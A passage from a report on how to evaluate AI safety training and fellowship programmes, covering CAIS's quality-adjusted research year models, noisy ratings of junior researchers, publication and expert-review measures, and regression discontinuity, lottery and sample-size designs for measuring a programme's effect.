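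Kidd's critic thinks that safety researchers at the leading companies have made almost no difference to how safe AI will be, and considers Kimi K2, a Chinese model, about as well aligned as anything Anthropic is developing. On this view, sending more people to those companies achieves little, however good the ratio looks. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work has some value and that he would like more people doing it.

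Kidd also worries about how quickly the gap is widening. He says the leading AI companies have been growing by a factor of two to three each year, while the number of people working in safety research has been growing by 25%. If the number of capabilities researchers doubled every year and the number of safety researchers grew by 25%, the ratio between them would rise from 10:1 to about 41:1 in three years. Company growth is only a rough guide to growth in capabilities research, since companies also hire salespeople, lawyers and safety staff.

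## Can a count be weighted by research quality?

An evaluator can make a count reflect research quality by weighting each person by an estimate of how much useful research they will do. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit, commissioned models that do this. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies them to four student programmes.

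### Quality-adjusted research years

The models' unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist at peak productivity, whose ability is average for machine learning. The work has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means keeping AI systems reliable when someone feeds them deliberately misleading inputs. Other work counts for more or less than this. The expected QARYs from one participant are

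*s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *g*(*t*) × *k*(*t*) d*t*

where the integral runs over the 60 years after the programme starts.

| Factor | Meaning | Values in the models |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, type of researcher | Value of an hour's work compared with a research scientist's, averaged over the careers the person might have | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| *a*, ability | Compared with the average machine learning researcher | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students |
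| *h*, time | Share of a full working year spent on research | 1 for full-time research |
| *r*, relevance | Value of the topic compared with adversarial robustness | 0 for topics CAIS thinks have little to do with safety; 10 for trojans (hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model) |
| *p*, productivity | Compared with the person's peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| *g*, discount | Value of research in year *t* compared with research now | Falls by 20% a year |
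| *k*, retention | Chance that the person still works in AI | Between 0 and 1 |

A programme's estimated benefit is the total QARYs of its participants minus the total for the same people without the programme. This accounts for participants who would have done the research anyway, but not for displacement, because the calculation leaves out the work of anyone who loses a job to a participant.

The simplest example in the post is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would start work in two years. The programme would lead them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Before discounting and the other adjustments, each participant produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. If half of them would have worked on adversarial robustness anyway, the benefit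 falls to 5.8 QARYs.

The discount matters far more. At 20% a year, 58 years of future research are worth about 2.9 years of research today, and the programme's 11.6 QARYs shrink to less than 0.6. A 10% discount would give 1.5 QARYs, and a 30% discount would give 0.3.

CAIS argues for 20% on the grounds that new research subjects tend to grow exponentially, so people who arrive early have an outsized influence. If work on how neural networks function internally had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. Others think the best safety research will need more advanced AI models and better concepts, which would make later work more valuable. In CAIS's models, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, a year of it today would be worth less than three months of that later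 research.

### Undergraduate stipends, step by step

The best-performing of the four programmes paid stipends to undergraduates doing safety research. Its budget was $50,000, enough for about 24 students. The post adds the factors in stages, and the estimated benefit changes at each stage.

| Factors included | High-school fellowship (Atlas) | Summer course (MLSS) | University group | Undergraduate stipends |
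|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students, all treated alike | 130 | 64 | 180 | 28 |
| Chance and type of research career | 350 | 90 | 170 | 130 |
| Ability and relevance | 3,100 | 340 | 980 | 900 |
| Productivity, retention and discounting | 43 | 6.4 | 50 | 17 |
| Final QARYs per $1 million | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The stipends' benefit rises from 28 to 130 QARYs because the students are more likely than those in the simple example to become researchers. It then rises to 900, almost entirely because of the topics they are expected to work on, since the model sets their ability at average. The last stage cuts it to 17, mainly because most of the research is years away.

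The full weighting ranks the programmes in the same order as a plain count of students per dollar would. The first stage gives the stipends 560 QARYs per million dollars, the university group 520, the summer course 190 and the high-school fellowship 15. The later stages widen the stipends' lead over the university group from 8% to a factor of 2.4. Different weights might change the order. According to the post, the university group, which includes PhD students who will do research sooner, comes first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

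Comparing a training programme with direct spending on research requires weights, because direct spending trains nobody. The post's benchmark is a talented scientist paid $500,000 to work on trojans for a year instead of on something irrelevant. That year counts as 84 QARYs. It is multiplied by 10 for the scientist's ability and by 10 for the topic, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce the result from 100 to 84. One reader couldn't see how funding one person could be worth so many years, and another looked for the tenfold ability factor in the published code and found only values of 1.

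The comparison between some of the programmes depends on that factor of 10. With it, the scientist produces 170 QARYs per million dollars, compared with 19 for the summer course. If the scientist had average ability, the figure would be about 17, slightly below the course's.

People disagree even more about how relevant the research is. The post estimates that two plausible views of its relevance could lead to results a thousand times apart. For the stipends, that is the difference between 17 years of research and 34 hours. Some people would even count the research as negative. Ryan Kidd of MATS has pointed out that the field seriously disagrees about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings, has made AI safer or more dangerous.

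CAIS's figures for events aimed at professionals depend heavily on a small assumption about relevance. CAIS estimated that a social event at a large machine learning conference, which cost about $5,200, produced 150 QARYs. That is 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, which would make the event 85 times as cost-effective as the stipends. The result comes from assuming that a few hundred attendees, including professors, would each shift their research very slightly towards safety. A reader who checked the code calculated that this amounted to about half a research year per attendee, and found it surprising. CAIS based its estimates of how far people's research would shift on practitioners' beliefs, and said it would rather survey participants before and after events in future.

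CAIS acknowledged that most of the assumptions were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and that it hadn't discussed the high-school fellowship's figures with the key organisers because they were too busy. It intended the models to inform decisions, not determine them. The models also give alumni no credit for work outside research, such as running a research organisation well or writing good legislation.

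### Rating people early

Ability hardly matters as a weight in the student models, because average ability ranges only from about 0.9 to 1.5, though one would expect it to be the most important weight if impact is heavy-tailed. According to the post, researchers' ability might turn out to vary by several orders of magnitude once they have publication records, but nobody could be nearly so confident about those differences beforehand.

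The 2026 auditor cited assessments of 60 junior researchers, which LawrenceC, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, published in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023). An anonymous senior safety researcher listed people they had met before 2021 and rated how promising each had seemed then and how promising each seemed at the time of rating. The 60 were those who had been junior back then and already wanted to work on AI safety.

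On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The small average means the rater had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall, but it is little evidence of accuracy, because large rises and falls cancel out. Most ratings were between 5 and 8, so a typical error of 1.37 points is nearly half of the range the rater mostly used. If the changes were normally distributed, almost half of the people's ratings changed by more than one point.

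The ratings of people who had made the best first impressions mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. Low first ratings varied more afterwards and tended to rise. The rater expected this pattern, because an extreme first impression is partly luck. The rater thought that even the people who kept their high ratings were likely to get a job at a safety organisation but probably wouldn't become top researchers. Neither of the two people who now seemed most promising had made a strong first impression.

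These errors would matter more in a weighted total than on the original scale. If each extra point meant twice the impact, an error of 1.37 points would make someone's weight wrong by a factor of 2.6. If each point meant ten times the impact, the factor would be 23. Steeper weights make the total depend more on judging a few people correctly, and this rater had misjudged the two who mattered most.

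The exercise has serious limits, some of which the rater mentioned. Both sets of ratings are one person's opinion. The rater guessed the first set years later, having kept no record, and by then may have known how some of the people had done. If so, hindsight probably made the two sets more similar, and the real first impressions were less accurate than they look. The later ratings are also estimates of promise, not measurements of research. A single meeting is a poor test compared with months of working together.

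MATS has begun to test more structured assessments. For its empirical research projects in summer 2026, it weighted applicants' scores 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. It multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the projects they had applied for. Someone with 8 out of 10 in every category would score 8.0 overall if their experience matched directly and 6.4 if it was distant. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports that MATS chose the weights by judgement and has since been checking them against the applicants its mentors ranked.

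MATS also used a language model to recommend applicants to individual mentors. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 recommendations with the mentors' choices. Mentors ranked the applicant in less than 1% of cases where the model recommended rejection and in 3% of cases where it recommended going further. The second figure was bound to be low because mentors rank only a handful of people each, but the model was more useful for ruling people out than for finding the best. Mentors could see its recommendations, so their choices weren't an independent check.

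A mentor's choice also doesn't show how good the fellow's research will be. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that, in an earlier round, a coding test modestly predicted which applicants mentors would rank, but didn't predict how highly mentors later rated the fellows' work. This may partly be because MATS had ratings only for people it had admitted, most of whom presumably did well on the test. Similarly, in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied 4,659 alumni of American programmes that train doctors to do research. They found that grades, test scores and other application measures predicted neither performance during training nor later research effort. Those programmes, too, had already rejected the applicants they thought weakest.

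### Publications and citations

An evaluator can wait for people to produce research instead of predicting how good it will be. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025, and that over 65% have published work from it. A publication rate is available soon after a fellowship ends, and outsiders can read the papers. Unlike a placement rate, it shows that fellows finished some work.

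Counting the fellows who have authored papers doesn't show whether the work was any good. A paper with four fellows as authors adds four people to the total, so a programme could raise its figure by putting fellows in larger teams or by adding authors who did little. If it counted papers instead, it could raise the figure by splitting projects into smaller ones. Counting only papers accepted by good conferences would help, but it would mean waiting several more months and depending on the luck of peer review. LawrenceC mentions a Redwood Research paper that received initial scores of 3, 5 and 9, and several papers that one conference rejected and the next chose for a talk.

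Citations usually take a few years, longer than the measures above, and show how much other researchers use a paper. Some of that use may have nothing to do with safety. For example, a safety technique that also makes AI models more capable will attract citations from people building those models. Citations can also miss influence outside research, since a report that persuades a regulator may attract none. They favour popular subjects too, which gives programmes a reason to steer fellows towards those subjects. *TastyBench*, which tests whether AI models can pick out good research, measures quality by how fast papers gain citations, but its creators suspect that this is a flawed proxy.

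### Blind expert review

A programme could ask experts to grade fellows' final papers without telling them who wrote each paper or which programme the writer attended. This would be the most direct measure of research quality, and it could give results within months. The experts could also notice flawed experiments that a publication count would miss.

It is less certain whether experts would agree with one another. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which collected human judgements of research ideas to test how well AI models judge them. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

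| Judgements included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set of pairs, with a score gap of at least two points out of five | 77% |

Two people choosing at random between two proposals would agree half the time, so the researchers at first barely did better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose only when Baig and colleagues kept just the most confident judgements, which made up less than a fifth of those compared after discussion. An evaluator of a fellowship couldn't discard the rest, because every fellow's paper needs a grade.

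Finished papers may be easier to judge than proposals, since they contain results. Many of the proposals also answered the same question, so the differences between them may have been small. But reviewers who agree can still all be wrong, particularly about an approach none of them was trained in. In a field with so few specialists, they may also recognise the author from the topic. Fellows could learn to write to the reviewers' tastes, and a programme that chose which papers to submit could leave out the weakest.

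Review also takes a lot of time. Scoring and discussing took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal. A full paper might take four hours, so four reviews for each of 120 fellows would take 1,920 hours if everyone wrote their own paper. That is nearly a year of full-time work for one researcher, and much of it would fall to the senior people whose time is scarcest. AI models can't yet do this work. The best of those tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices in the final set 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. A programme could instead grade a random sample of papers, which would be enough to compare whole rounds but not individual fellows.

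### Case studies

If a few alumni account for most of a programme's impact, it may be better to study those few closely than to grade everyone. A case study can cover things that papers leave out, such as founding an organisation or changing a company's policy, and can examine what the person would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours built its estimates of its top career changes this way. According to its co-founder Benjamin Todd, it later had a third party do the interviews so that people would feel less pressure to give flattering answers. It also estimated the impact of a random sample of more ordinary career changes for comparison. Todd estimated that all its impact evaluation took around 5% to 10% of the team's time.

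Case studies are slow, because nobody knows at first whom to study. LawrenceC heard about AI safety in 2014, and the next year the organiser of a workshop told him he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute. By early 2023 he had worked on at least five papers in a year that he was proud of. Beth Barnes, who was then running the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, told him that an AI lab had once discussed firing her. An evaluator choosing alumni to study after two or three years could easily have passed over both. (These are success stories that LawrenceC picked to encourage people, so they don't show how often rejected people do well.)

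By the time it is clear which alumni are most valuable, the programme may have different mentors, a different curriculum and a much larger intake. Case studies are also the easiest of these measures to game, because the programme usually picks the cases. It can present its best alumni as typical and leave out anyone who did harm. Setting a selection rule in advance would limit this, especially if the rule included some alumni drawn at random.

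### Publishing the parts

A placement count depends mainly on one judgement about what to count as a safety job, and readers can usually see that it is contestable. A QARY total multiplies several judgements into a single number that looks more exact. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 32. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the total would still typically be wrong by a factor of nearly five.

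A weighted total also makes readers rely on the evaluator's view of which research is useful. Suppose one programme adds 40 researchers on one topic and another adds 15 on a second topic, which the evaluator thinks is five times as valuable. The published totals are 40 and 75. A funder who thinks the topics are equally valuable would prefer the first programme, but can't tell this from the totals. If the headcounts, topics and weights were listed separately, the funder could quickly recalculate the totals using their own weights.

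There are good reasons to calculate a weighted total, but not to publish it alone. The usual one is that somebody has to choose the weights eventually. A funder with money for one programme must decide whether 40 researchers on one topic are better than 15 on another, and a funder who uses a plain headcount is also choosing weights, by treating everyone as equal. A long list of separate results also lets a programme draw attention to whichever looks best. CAIS published its code and showed the estimate at every stage, so readers could question its assumptions of tenfold ability for the scientist and half a research year per guest at a social event.

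A programme could do the same, mostly with information it already has. It could list how many alumni do research and on which topics, what they have published, how outside reviewers graded a sample of that work, and how many alumni would probably have entered the field anyway, with a range for each estimate. MATS already asks mentors to rate fellows on research execution, specialist skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, according to its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* Keeping these four ratings separate would be useful because Kidd and his critic disagree about how much a fellow's knowledge of AI safety should count compared with skill at running experiments, and an average would hide how fellows scored on each.

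## What study would measure a programme's effect?

To estimate how many alumni would have entered AI safety anyway, an evaluator needs to know what happened to similar people who didn't take part. Selective programmes have a list of such people, because they turn away most applicants and usually keep their scores and contact details. An evaluator can use these records in three ways, which differ in how they account for programmes admitting the applicants they rate highest.

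### Comparing near misses with people who just got in

A near-miss applicant is someone who scored just below a programme's admission cutoff. The simplest design compares near misses with the people who only just got in:

1. Take the scores that staff used when they made their decisions, and find the cutoff.
2. Choose a band on each side of it, such as the 30 lowest-scoring people admitted and the 30 highest-scoring people rejected.
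3. Find out what everyone in both groups is doing at a fixed time after the decision.
4. Subtract the share of near misses who have safety jobs from the share of admitted applicants who do.

The result is the programme's average effect on people near the cutoff, provided that the two groups would have done equally well without it. The higher-scoring group would probably have done better anyway, because scores presumably predict later success to some degree, so the comparison tends to overstate the effect. A narrower band of scores reduces this bias but leaves fewer people to compare.

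The people who just got in had higher scores than the near misses, which biases the comparison in the programme's favour. If they still do no better, the programme probably did little for them. The bias is smaller when scores are noisy, because luck then has more influence on who gets in. If admission scores are as noisy as the ratings of the 60 junior researchers, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two applicants may mean very little.

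### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity design uses the same data but corrects for the scores. The evaluator plots each applicant's outcome against their score, fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to the people above it, and measures the gap between the lines where they meet the cutoff. If the programme had no effect, the share with safety jobs should rise smoothly with the score, without a jump. In its simplest form, the equation is

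*Y*ᵢ = α + τ*D*ᵢ + β(*S*ᵢ − *c*) + γ*D*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ − *c*) + εᵢ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Y*ᵢ | 1 if applicant *i* has a safety job when the evaluator checks, otherwise 0 |
| *S*ᵢ − *c* | How far the applicant's score is above or below the cutoff *c* |
| *D*ᵢ | 1 if the programme admitted the applicant, otherwise 0 |
| α | Expected share with safety jobs among rejected applicants right at the cutoff |
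| τ | The jump at the cutoff, which is the estimated effect of admission |
| β | How much the share rises with each extra point among rejected applicants |
| γ | How much steeper or flatter this rise is among admitted applicants |
| εᵢ | Everything else that affects the outcome |

Suppose that 45% of applicants at the cutoff would get safety jobs without the programme, that each extra point of score raises this share by 5 percentage points, and that admission raises it by 15. Suppose also that, among applicants within two points of the cutoff, those admitted scored one point above it on average and those rejected scored one point below. About 65% of the admitted applicants will then have safety jobs, compared with 40% of the rejected applicants. The near-miss comparison gives an effect of 25 percentage points, but 10 of these come from the difference in scores, and the regression gives the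 correct figure of 15.

The design assumes that only admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. That assumption would fail if staff raised the scores of borderline applicants they liked, because the people just above the cutoff would then differ from those just below it in ways the score doesn't record. An evaluator can look for possible signs of this, such as a cluster of applicants just above the cutoff, or a jump at the cutoff in something admission can't have affected, like the number of papers people had published before applying.

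Some people who get an offer don't take part, and some who are rejected get in later. An evaluator shouldn't drop either group from the comparison, since people who decline a place often have a better offer. If 90% of applicants just above the cutoff take part and 10% of those just below it do so in a later round, an offer raises the chance of taking part by only 80 percentage points. If the share of applicants who get safety jobs is 12 points higher just above the cutoff, this implies that taking part raises the chance of a safety job by 12 / 0.8 = 15 points. This calculation assumes that rejection affects people's careers only by keeping them out of the programme, which isn't true if it also discourages them.

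### A lottery near the cutoff

In a lottery, staff would admit the clearly strongest applicants, reject the clearly weakest, and draw lots among the rest for the remaining places. The evaluator would later compare everyone who won the draw, including those who turned down their place, with everyone who lost.

A lottery needs the weakest assumptions because chance alone decides who in the draw gets an offer. Winners and losers will differ slightly by luck, but the margin of error allows for that. The evaluator still has to follow up both groups equally well. The result is the average effect of an offer on the people in the draw. If the draw includes a wider band of applicants, the result covers more of them, but staff have to turn away more people they would have preferred to admit.

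One commenter on the 2026 audit suggested a version in which every applicant gets a place but is randomly assigned to one of several programmes. This would be a good way to compare two bootcamps, but it would find no difference if both were equally useful or equally useless.

None of the three designs measures displacement. If admitted applicants took jobs that narrowly rejected applicants would otherwise have had, the estimated effect would be too high.

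### A study from stored records

The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity study that programmes could run with records they already have. They would take the scores from past rounds and look up what admitted applicants and near misses are doing now. The main outcome would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and the secondary outcome whether they have published. Evaluators can find both on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so they wouldn't need a survey.

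The evaluator should publish the definitions of these outcomes and the planned analysis, with a date stamp, before anyone looks at the data. The auditor also wanted the people who classify each career not to know who had been admitted. A LinkedIn profile often lists the fellowship, so someone else would have to remove that entry first, along with any mention of the programme in the applicant's other posts and papers.

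An evaluator should record when each person started a safety job, not just whether they had one on a given date. This matters especially for a programme like MATS, which aims mainly at speed-ups. The auditor thought this aim could make a threshold study easier, since the time to someone's first safety job is easy to observe. Suppose 50% of admitted applicants and 25% of near misses have safety jobs after six months, but 65% and 63% have them after three years. The programme has mostly helped people start sooner, and it would look far better in a check at six months than in one at three years.

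Applicants gave their information so that a programme could decide whether to admit them. The auditor said that to use it to study their careers, a programme would need either fresh consent or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in doing so. It would also need to replace names with codes during the analysis and avoid reporting on individuals. In future, it could add a consent box to the application form. Asking past applicants for consent now would bring back the non-response problem that surveys have.

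Another commenter, who was used to stricter standards in global health, disliked retrospective studies because they are easy to manipulate. A programme could analyse its own records in private and publish the analysis only if the results were favourable. Publishing the analysis plan in advance doesn't prevent this if the programme has already looked at the data. A funder could reduce this risk by requiring all its grantees to give their records to an outside evaluator, so that no programme could choose whether to take part after seeing its results.

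The scores may also be inconsistent. One experienced hiring manager described a recruitment round that failed because panellists disagreed about what made a strong candidate, and the final scores didn't show it. Random disagreement isn't a serious problem for a discontinuity study, and even makes applicants near the cutoff more alike. But if a programme changed its scoring between rounds, a 7 in one round may not mean the same as a 7 in the next. The evaluator should then use a separate cutoff and fit separate lines for each round.

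### How many people would it take?

Suppose a fellowship raises the share of people near its cutoff who get safety jobs from 45% to 60%. That would be a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170 people per group.

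A discontinuity design needs considerably more people than a randomised trial. Everyone above the cutoff has both a higher score and a place, so it is hard to separate the effect of the place from differences related to the score. The number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between having a place and the score. If scores are spread evenly across a band with the cutoff in the middle, ρ² is 0.75 and the study needs four times as many people.

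| Safety jobs among admitted applicants, against 45% of the others | Per group, simple comparison or lottery | Per group, discontinuity design |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 93 | 372 |
| 60% | 170 | 680 |
| 55% | 388 | 1,552 |
| 50% | 1,560 | 6,240 |

Smaller effects are possible. In a trial that added LinkedIn training to a job-readiness programme, 77% of those who received the training were employed at the end, compared with 70% of the others. A trial of a fellowship would need about 620 people per group to detect a difference of that size.

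Most AI safety programmes are much too small to do this alone. Even if ARENA counted every participant as near the cutoff, it would need seven rounds of 26 people for a simple comparison. LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 participants at a time, would need between 11 and 15 rounds. MATS had 120 fellows in summer 2026, but if only the 40 weakest were close to the cutoff, it would need five rounds of that size. The main exception is SPAR, which expects to accept well over 500 people from its latest round.

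Programmes can partly make up for having few participants by following more of the people they rejected. With four rejected applicants for each one admitted, the simple comparison needs about 105 admitted applicants and 420 rejected ones. MATS could then run the study with three rounds instead of five. But the extra applicants would have lower scores, which would make the admitted and rejected groups less alike.

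Because of these numbers, the auditor thought programmes should ideally pool their data. An evaluator could measure each score as a distance from that programme's cutoff, put the scores on a common scale, and estimate an average effect across programmes. However, the evaluator would learn little about any single programme, and would have to identify people who applied to several. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons, which will hold information on participants and job applicants who consent, and the auditor thought it could provide most of what such a study needs.

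A small study could do harm if people misread it. Suppose a programme followed 60 participants and a comparison group of 60, and found 60% and 45% in safety jobs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from −3 to 33 percentage points. Because the result isn't statistically significant, readers might conclude that the programme doesn't work, but the data are also consistent with a very large effect. Commenters on the audit raised this concern, and one pointed out that a small study can still inform decisions if evaluators report the range of likely effects as well as whether the result is significant. For example, a funder who had expected an effect of 50 points would have good reason to lower that estimate.

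### What similar studies have found

The closest example is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), which examined the Veni, a €250,000 Dutch grant for people who had recently finished a PhD. Reviewers score the proposals, and the funder awards grants only to those above a hard cutoff. The study compared applicants in the two ranks just above the cutoff in each competition with those in the two ranks just below it.

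| Later outcome | Just above the cutoff | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a midcareer grant from the same programme | 59% | 40% |
| Won one | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni. Bol and colleagues found no comparable jump in grants between other neighbouring ranks, which makes it unlikely that the winners received more simply because they were better applicants.

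But the grant didn't measurably improve their research. Publications and citations rose smoothly with rank both before and after the competition, with no jump at the cutoff. Judged by careers alone, the grant would have looked like a great success. An AI safety fellowship could similarly help people get jobs by giving them a well-known name for their CV, without making them better researchers. A study of fellowships therefore needs to measure research outcomes, even if they are harder to measure than employment.

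The Dutch results also show that narrowly losing led people to apply for fewer grants afterwards. If they had applied as often as the winners, with their success rate unchanged, about 15% of them would have won a midcareer grant. Their lower application rate therefore explains roughly 30% of the 16-point gap. If rejection from a fellowship discourages people in the same way, a near-miss study will count the harm to rejected applicants as a benefit to those admitted.

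A later study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, checked whether the Dutch findings hold elsewhere and extended the comparison from people near the cutoff to all applicants. Early winners have a better chance of later funding across multiple funders and countries, according to the Research on Research Institute's summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*.

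Applicants who narrowly miss out on funding can also go on to do better work than those who narrowly win it. *Early-career setback and future career impact* compared these two groups among applicants for grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Those who narrowly missed out received an average of $0.29 million less from the agency over the next five years, but their later research performed better, and the gap in agency funding disappeared in the following five years. A fellowship study that followed applicants for only 18 months would miss a recovery like this.

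Two organisers of EAGxAustralia, an effective altruism conference, tried to measure its effect on attendees. The conference took place in Melbourne in September 2023 and had about 300 successful applicants. In 2024, Fodor and Tidmarsh reported how attendees had changed between a survey before the conference and another six months later. They compared this with the change among people on a mailing list and in online groups who hadn't attended. This difference-in-differences design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

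Of the 20 numerical measures, which included donations, friendships and job applications, only donations changed significantly more in one group than in the other. The organisers didn't believe even that result, because many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June and the follow-up survey asked only about the previous six months. They concluded that the conference probably hadn't changed most attendees' attitudes or behaviour much.

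Only 78 people answered both surveys in their study. A reader estimated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting a change of the size they seemed to observe, and that it needed about 200 people per group. The groups also started out very different. Attendees had about 13 friends in the movement, compared with five for the others, and had been to nearly twice as many events. The conference had turned some applicants away, so its organisers could have used those who narrowly missed out as the comparison group instead. Fodor and Tidmarsh recommended a lottery for larger conferences, with about 60 borderline applicants split in half. This would give a fairer comparison, but the sample would still be too small. If the true shares were 60% and 45%, a lottery with 30 people in each group would detect the difference only about 22% of the time.

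Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work in animal charities, ran one randomised trial of its hour-long advice calls and another of its nine-week online course. It published its plans in advance, then invited a randomly chosen half of the applicants and turned down the other half.

| | Advice calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
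| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least a tenth of the course, 42 all of it |
| Largest reported difference | Career-related actions | Career plans |

In a survey six months after they applied, the share of people who said they had found a new role in which they could help animals was about ten percentage points higher among those invited to a call than in the control group. People invited to the course were more likely than their control group to have changed their long-term plans. But people in the control groups were less likely to complete the survey, so those who answered from each group were no longer a random half of the applicants. A research organisation reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant.

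Animal Advocacy Careers also checked applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, and considered the results promising. Using LinkedIn avoided the problem of missing replies, but the period was probably too short for most people to have carried out their plans. The trials don't settle whether career advice works, but they show that a small organisation can randomise its applicants, and that public career records are a better source than a survey the control group has little reason to answer.

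### Should a fellowship run a trial?

Several commenters on the audit urged programmes to randomise. Kidd thought randomising at MATS would give useful data but wouldn't have much impact. Because he expects powerful AI soon, he thinks that every cohort matters and that admitting slightly worse fellows could do a lot of harm if it wasted the best mentors' time. He also considered 6 to 18 months a long time to wait for results.

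The auditor replied that short timelines are a reason to prefer her retrospective design, which doesn't change who gets in. It also involves much less waiting. By October 2026, any programme could examine the rounds whose applicants it had chosen before April 2025, because 18 months had already passed. Kidd's objection is much stronger against a lottery, but drawing lots among borderline applicants loses almost nothing if staff can't tell them apart. If staff can rank them, the lottery should cover a narrower band of applicants.

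Another commenter thought the programmes plainly work and that nobody should spend money on checking. The commenter wanted programmes to hire a talented product manager instead and reward that person for improving a short-term performance metric. The American job-training centres worked under a similar arrangement, and their short-term measures were poor indicators of how much the centres helped people.

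Any study at MATS is complicated by the fact that each mentor chooses their own fellows, so there is no single cutoff. A retrospective study could compare the last person each mentor accepted with the next person on that mentor's list. With 100 mentors, each round would produce up to 100 such pairs. Some of the runners-up will have joined MATS under another mentor, and the evaluator would have to allow for them as for other rejected applicants who get in later. For a lottery, mentors could name two people they would be equally happy to accept for their last place and let MATS choose between them at random, though some mentors would probably refuse.

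A discontinuity study works with any cutoff that staff apply consistently, including a fixed admission standard like the one at ML4Good. A standard fixed in advance may be better than a limit on places, because staff can't move it to let in someone they like. If staff instead looked at the scores first and put the cutoff at a natural gap, the people on either side would differ more than usual, which would be a problem for the study.

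Rejected applicants often find another programme. Suppose any good fellowship raises the chance of a safety job from 45% to 60%, and 40% of near misses do a different fellowship that is just as good. Then 51% of near misses get safety jobs, so the measured effect falls from 15 points to 9, and a simple comparison needs about 475 people per group to detect it. A funder deciding whether to support this programme should use the 9-point figure, at least if the other programmes have spare places. If they are full, each near miss who gets in elsewhere takes somebody's place, and the 9 points understate what the field would lose without this programme. A funder deciding whether to pay for fellowships at all needs the 15-point figure, and estimating it requires knowing what each rejected applicant did next.

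The most serious objection, from the commenter who had worked with ML4Good, is that a few participants may account for most of a programme's impact, and a study near the cutoff would never compare them with anybody. The auditor accepted that her design doesn't give an average effect for everyone admitted. She thought it would help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. If she is right that the best applicants need a fellowship least, the effect could be larger near the cutoff than at the top, but a study near the cutoff can't test this.

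A lottery that included the strongest applicants could test whether a programme produces more exceptional researchers, but the programme would have to deliberately reject some of those applicants. The study would also have to be very large, because exceptional researchers are so rare. If a fellowship doubled the share of its participants who became exceptional researchers, from 1% to 2%, an evaluator would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect the difference. Each group would be more than four times the number of alumni MATS had in early 2026.

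Organisers of the Australian conference suggested using people who were accepted but couldn't attend as another comparison group for strong applicants. One event had too few of these people, but the organisers thought several years of conferences might produce enough. For fellowships, the reason someone didn't attend would matter a great deal. Including people who declined because they had a better job would make the programme look worse than it is. People who couldn't get a visa would be a fairer comparison, if the evaluator allowed for how visa problems affected their later job searches.

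Lotteries may also seem unfair, since one of the best applicants could lose a place by chance. One commenter replied that admissions already depend partly on luck, and that a programme would be more honest about this if it explained the draw beforehand. The programme could also give applicants who lose the draw a certificate stating that they had qualified for it. Given what happened to the Dutch near misses, the certificate might help if it persuaded these applicants to keep applying.

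Cost is a weaker objection. The Australian study cost about A$10,000, including staff time. Another commenter proposed paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. A simple comparison would need 340 people to detect a difference between rates of 60% and 45%. Paying that many would cost $17,000, which is small compared with the $50 million that Kairos received in 2026.

By October 2026, no AI safety programme appeared to have begun any of these studies. ML4Good came closest, saying it aimed to have a comparison group for its next round. Kidd didn't say whether MATS's new impact analysis would include rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving funds many of the programmes and could ask them to pool their records. It has said only that it is considering an internal project on clearer standards for how applicants to its careers funding track their results.
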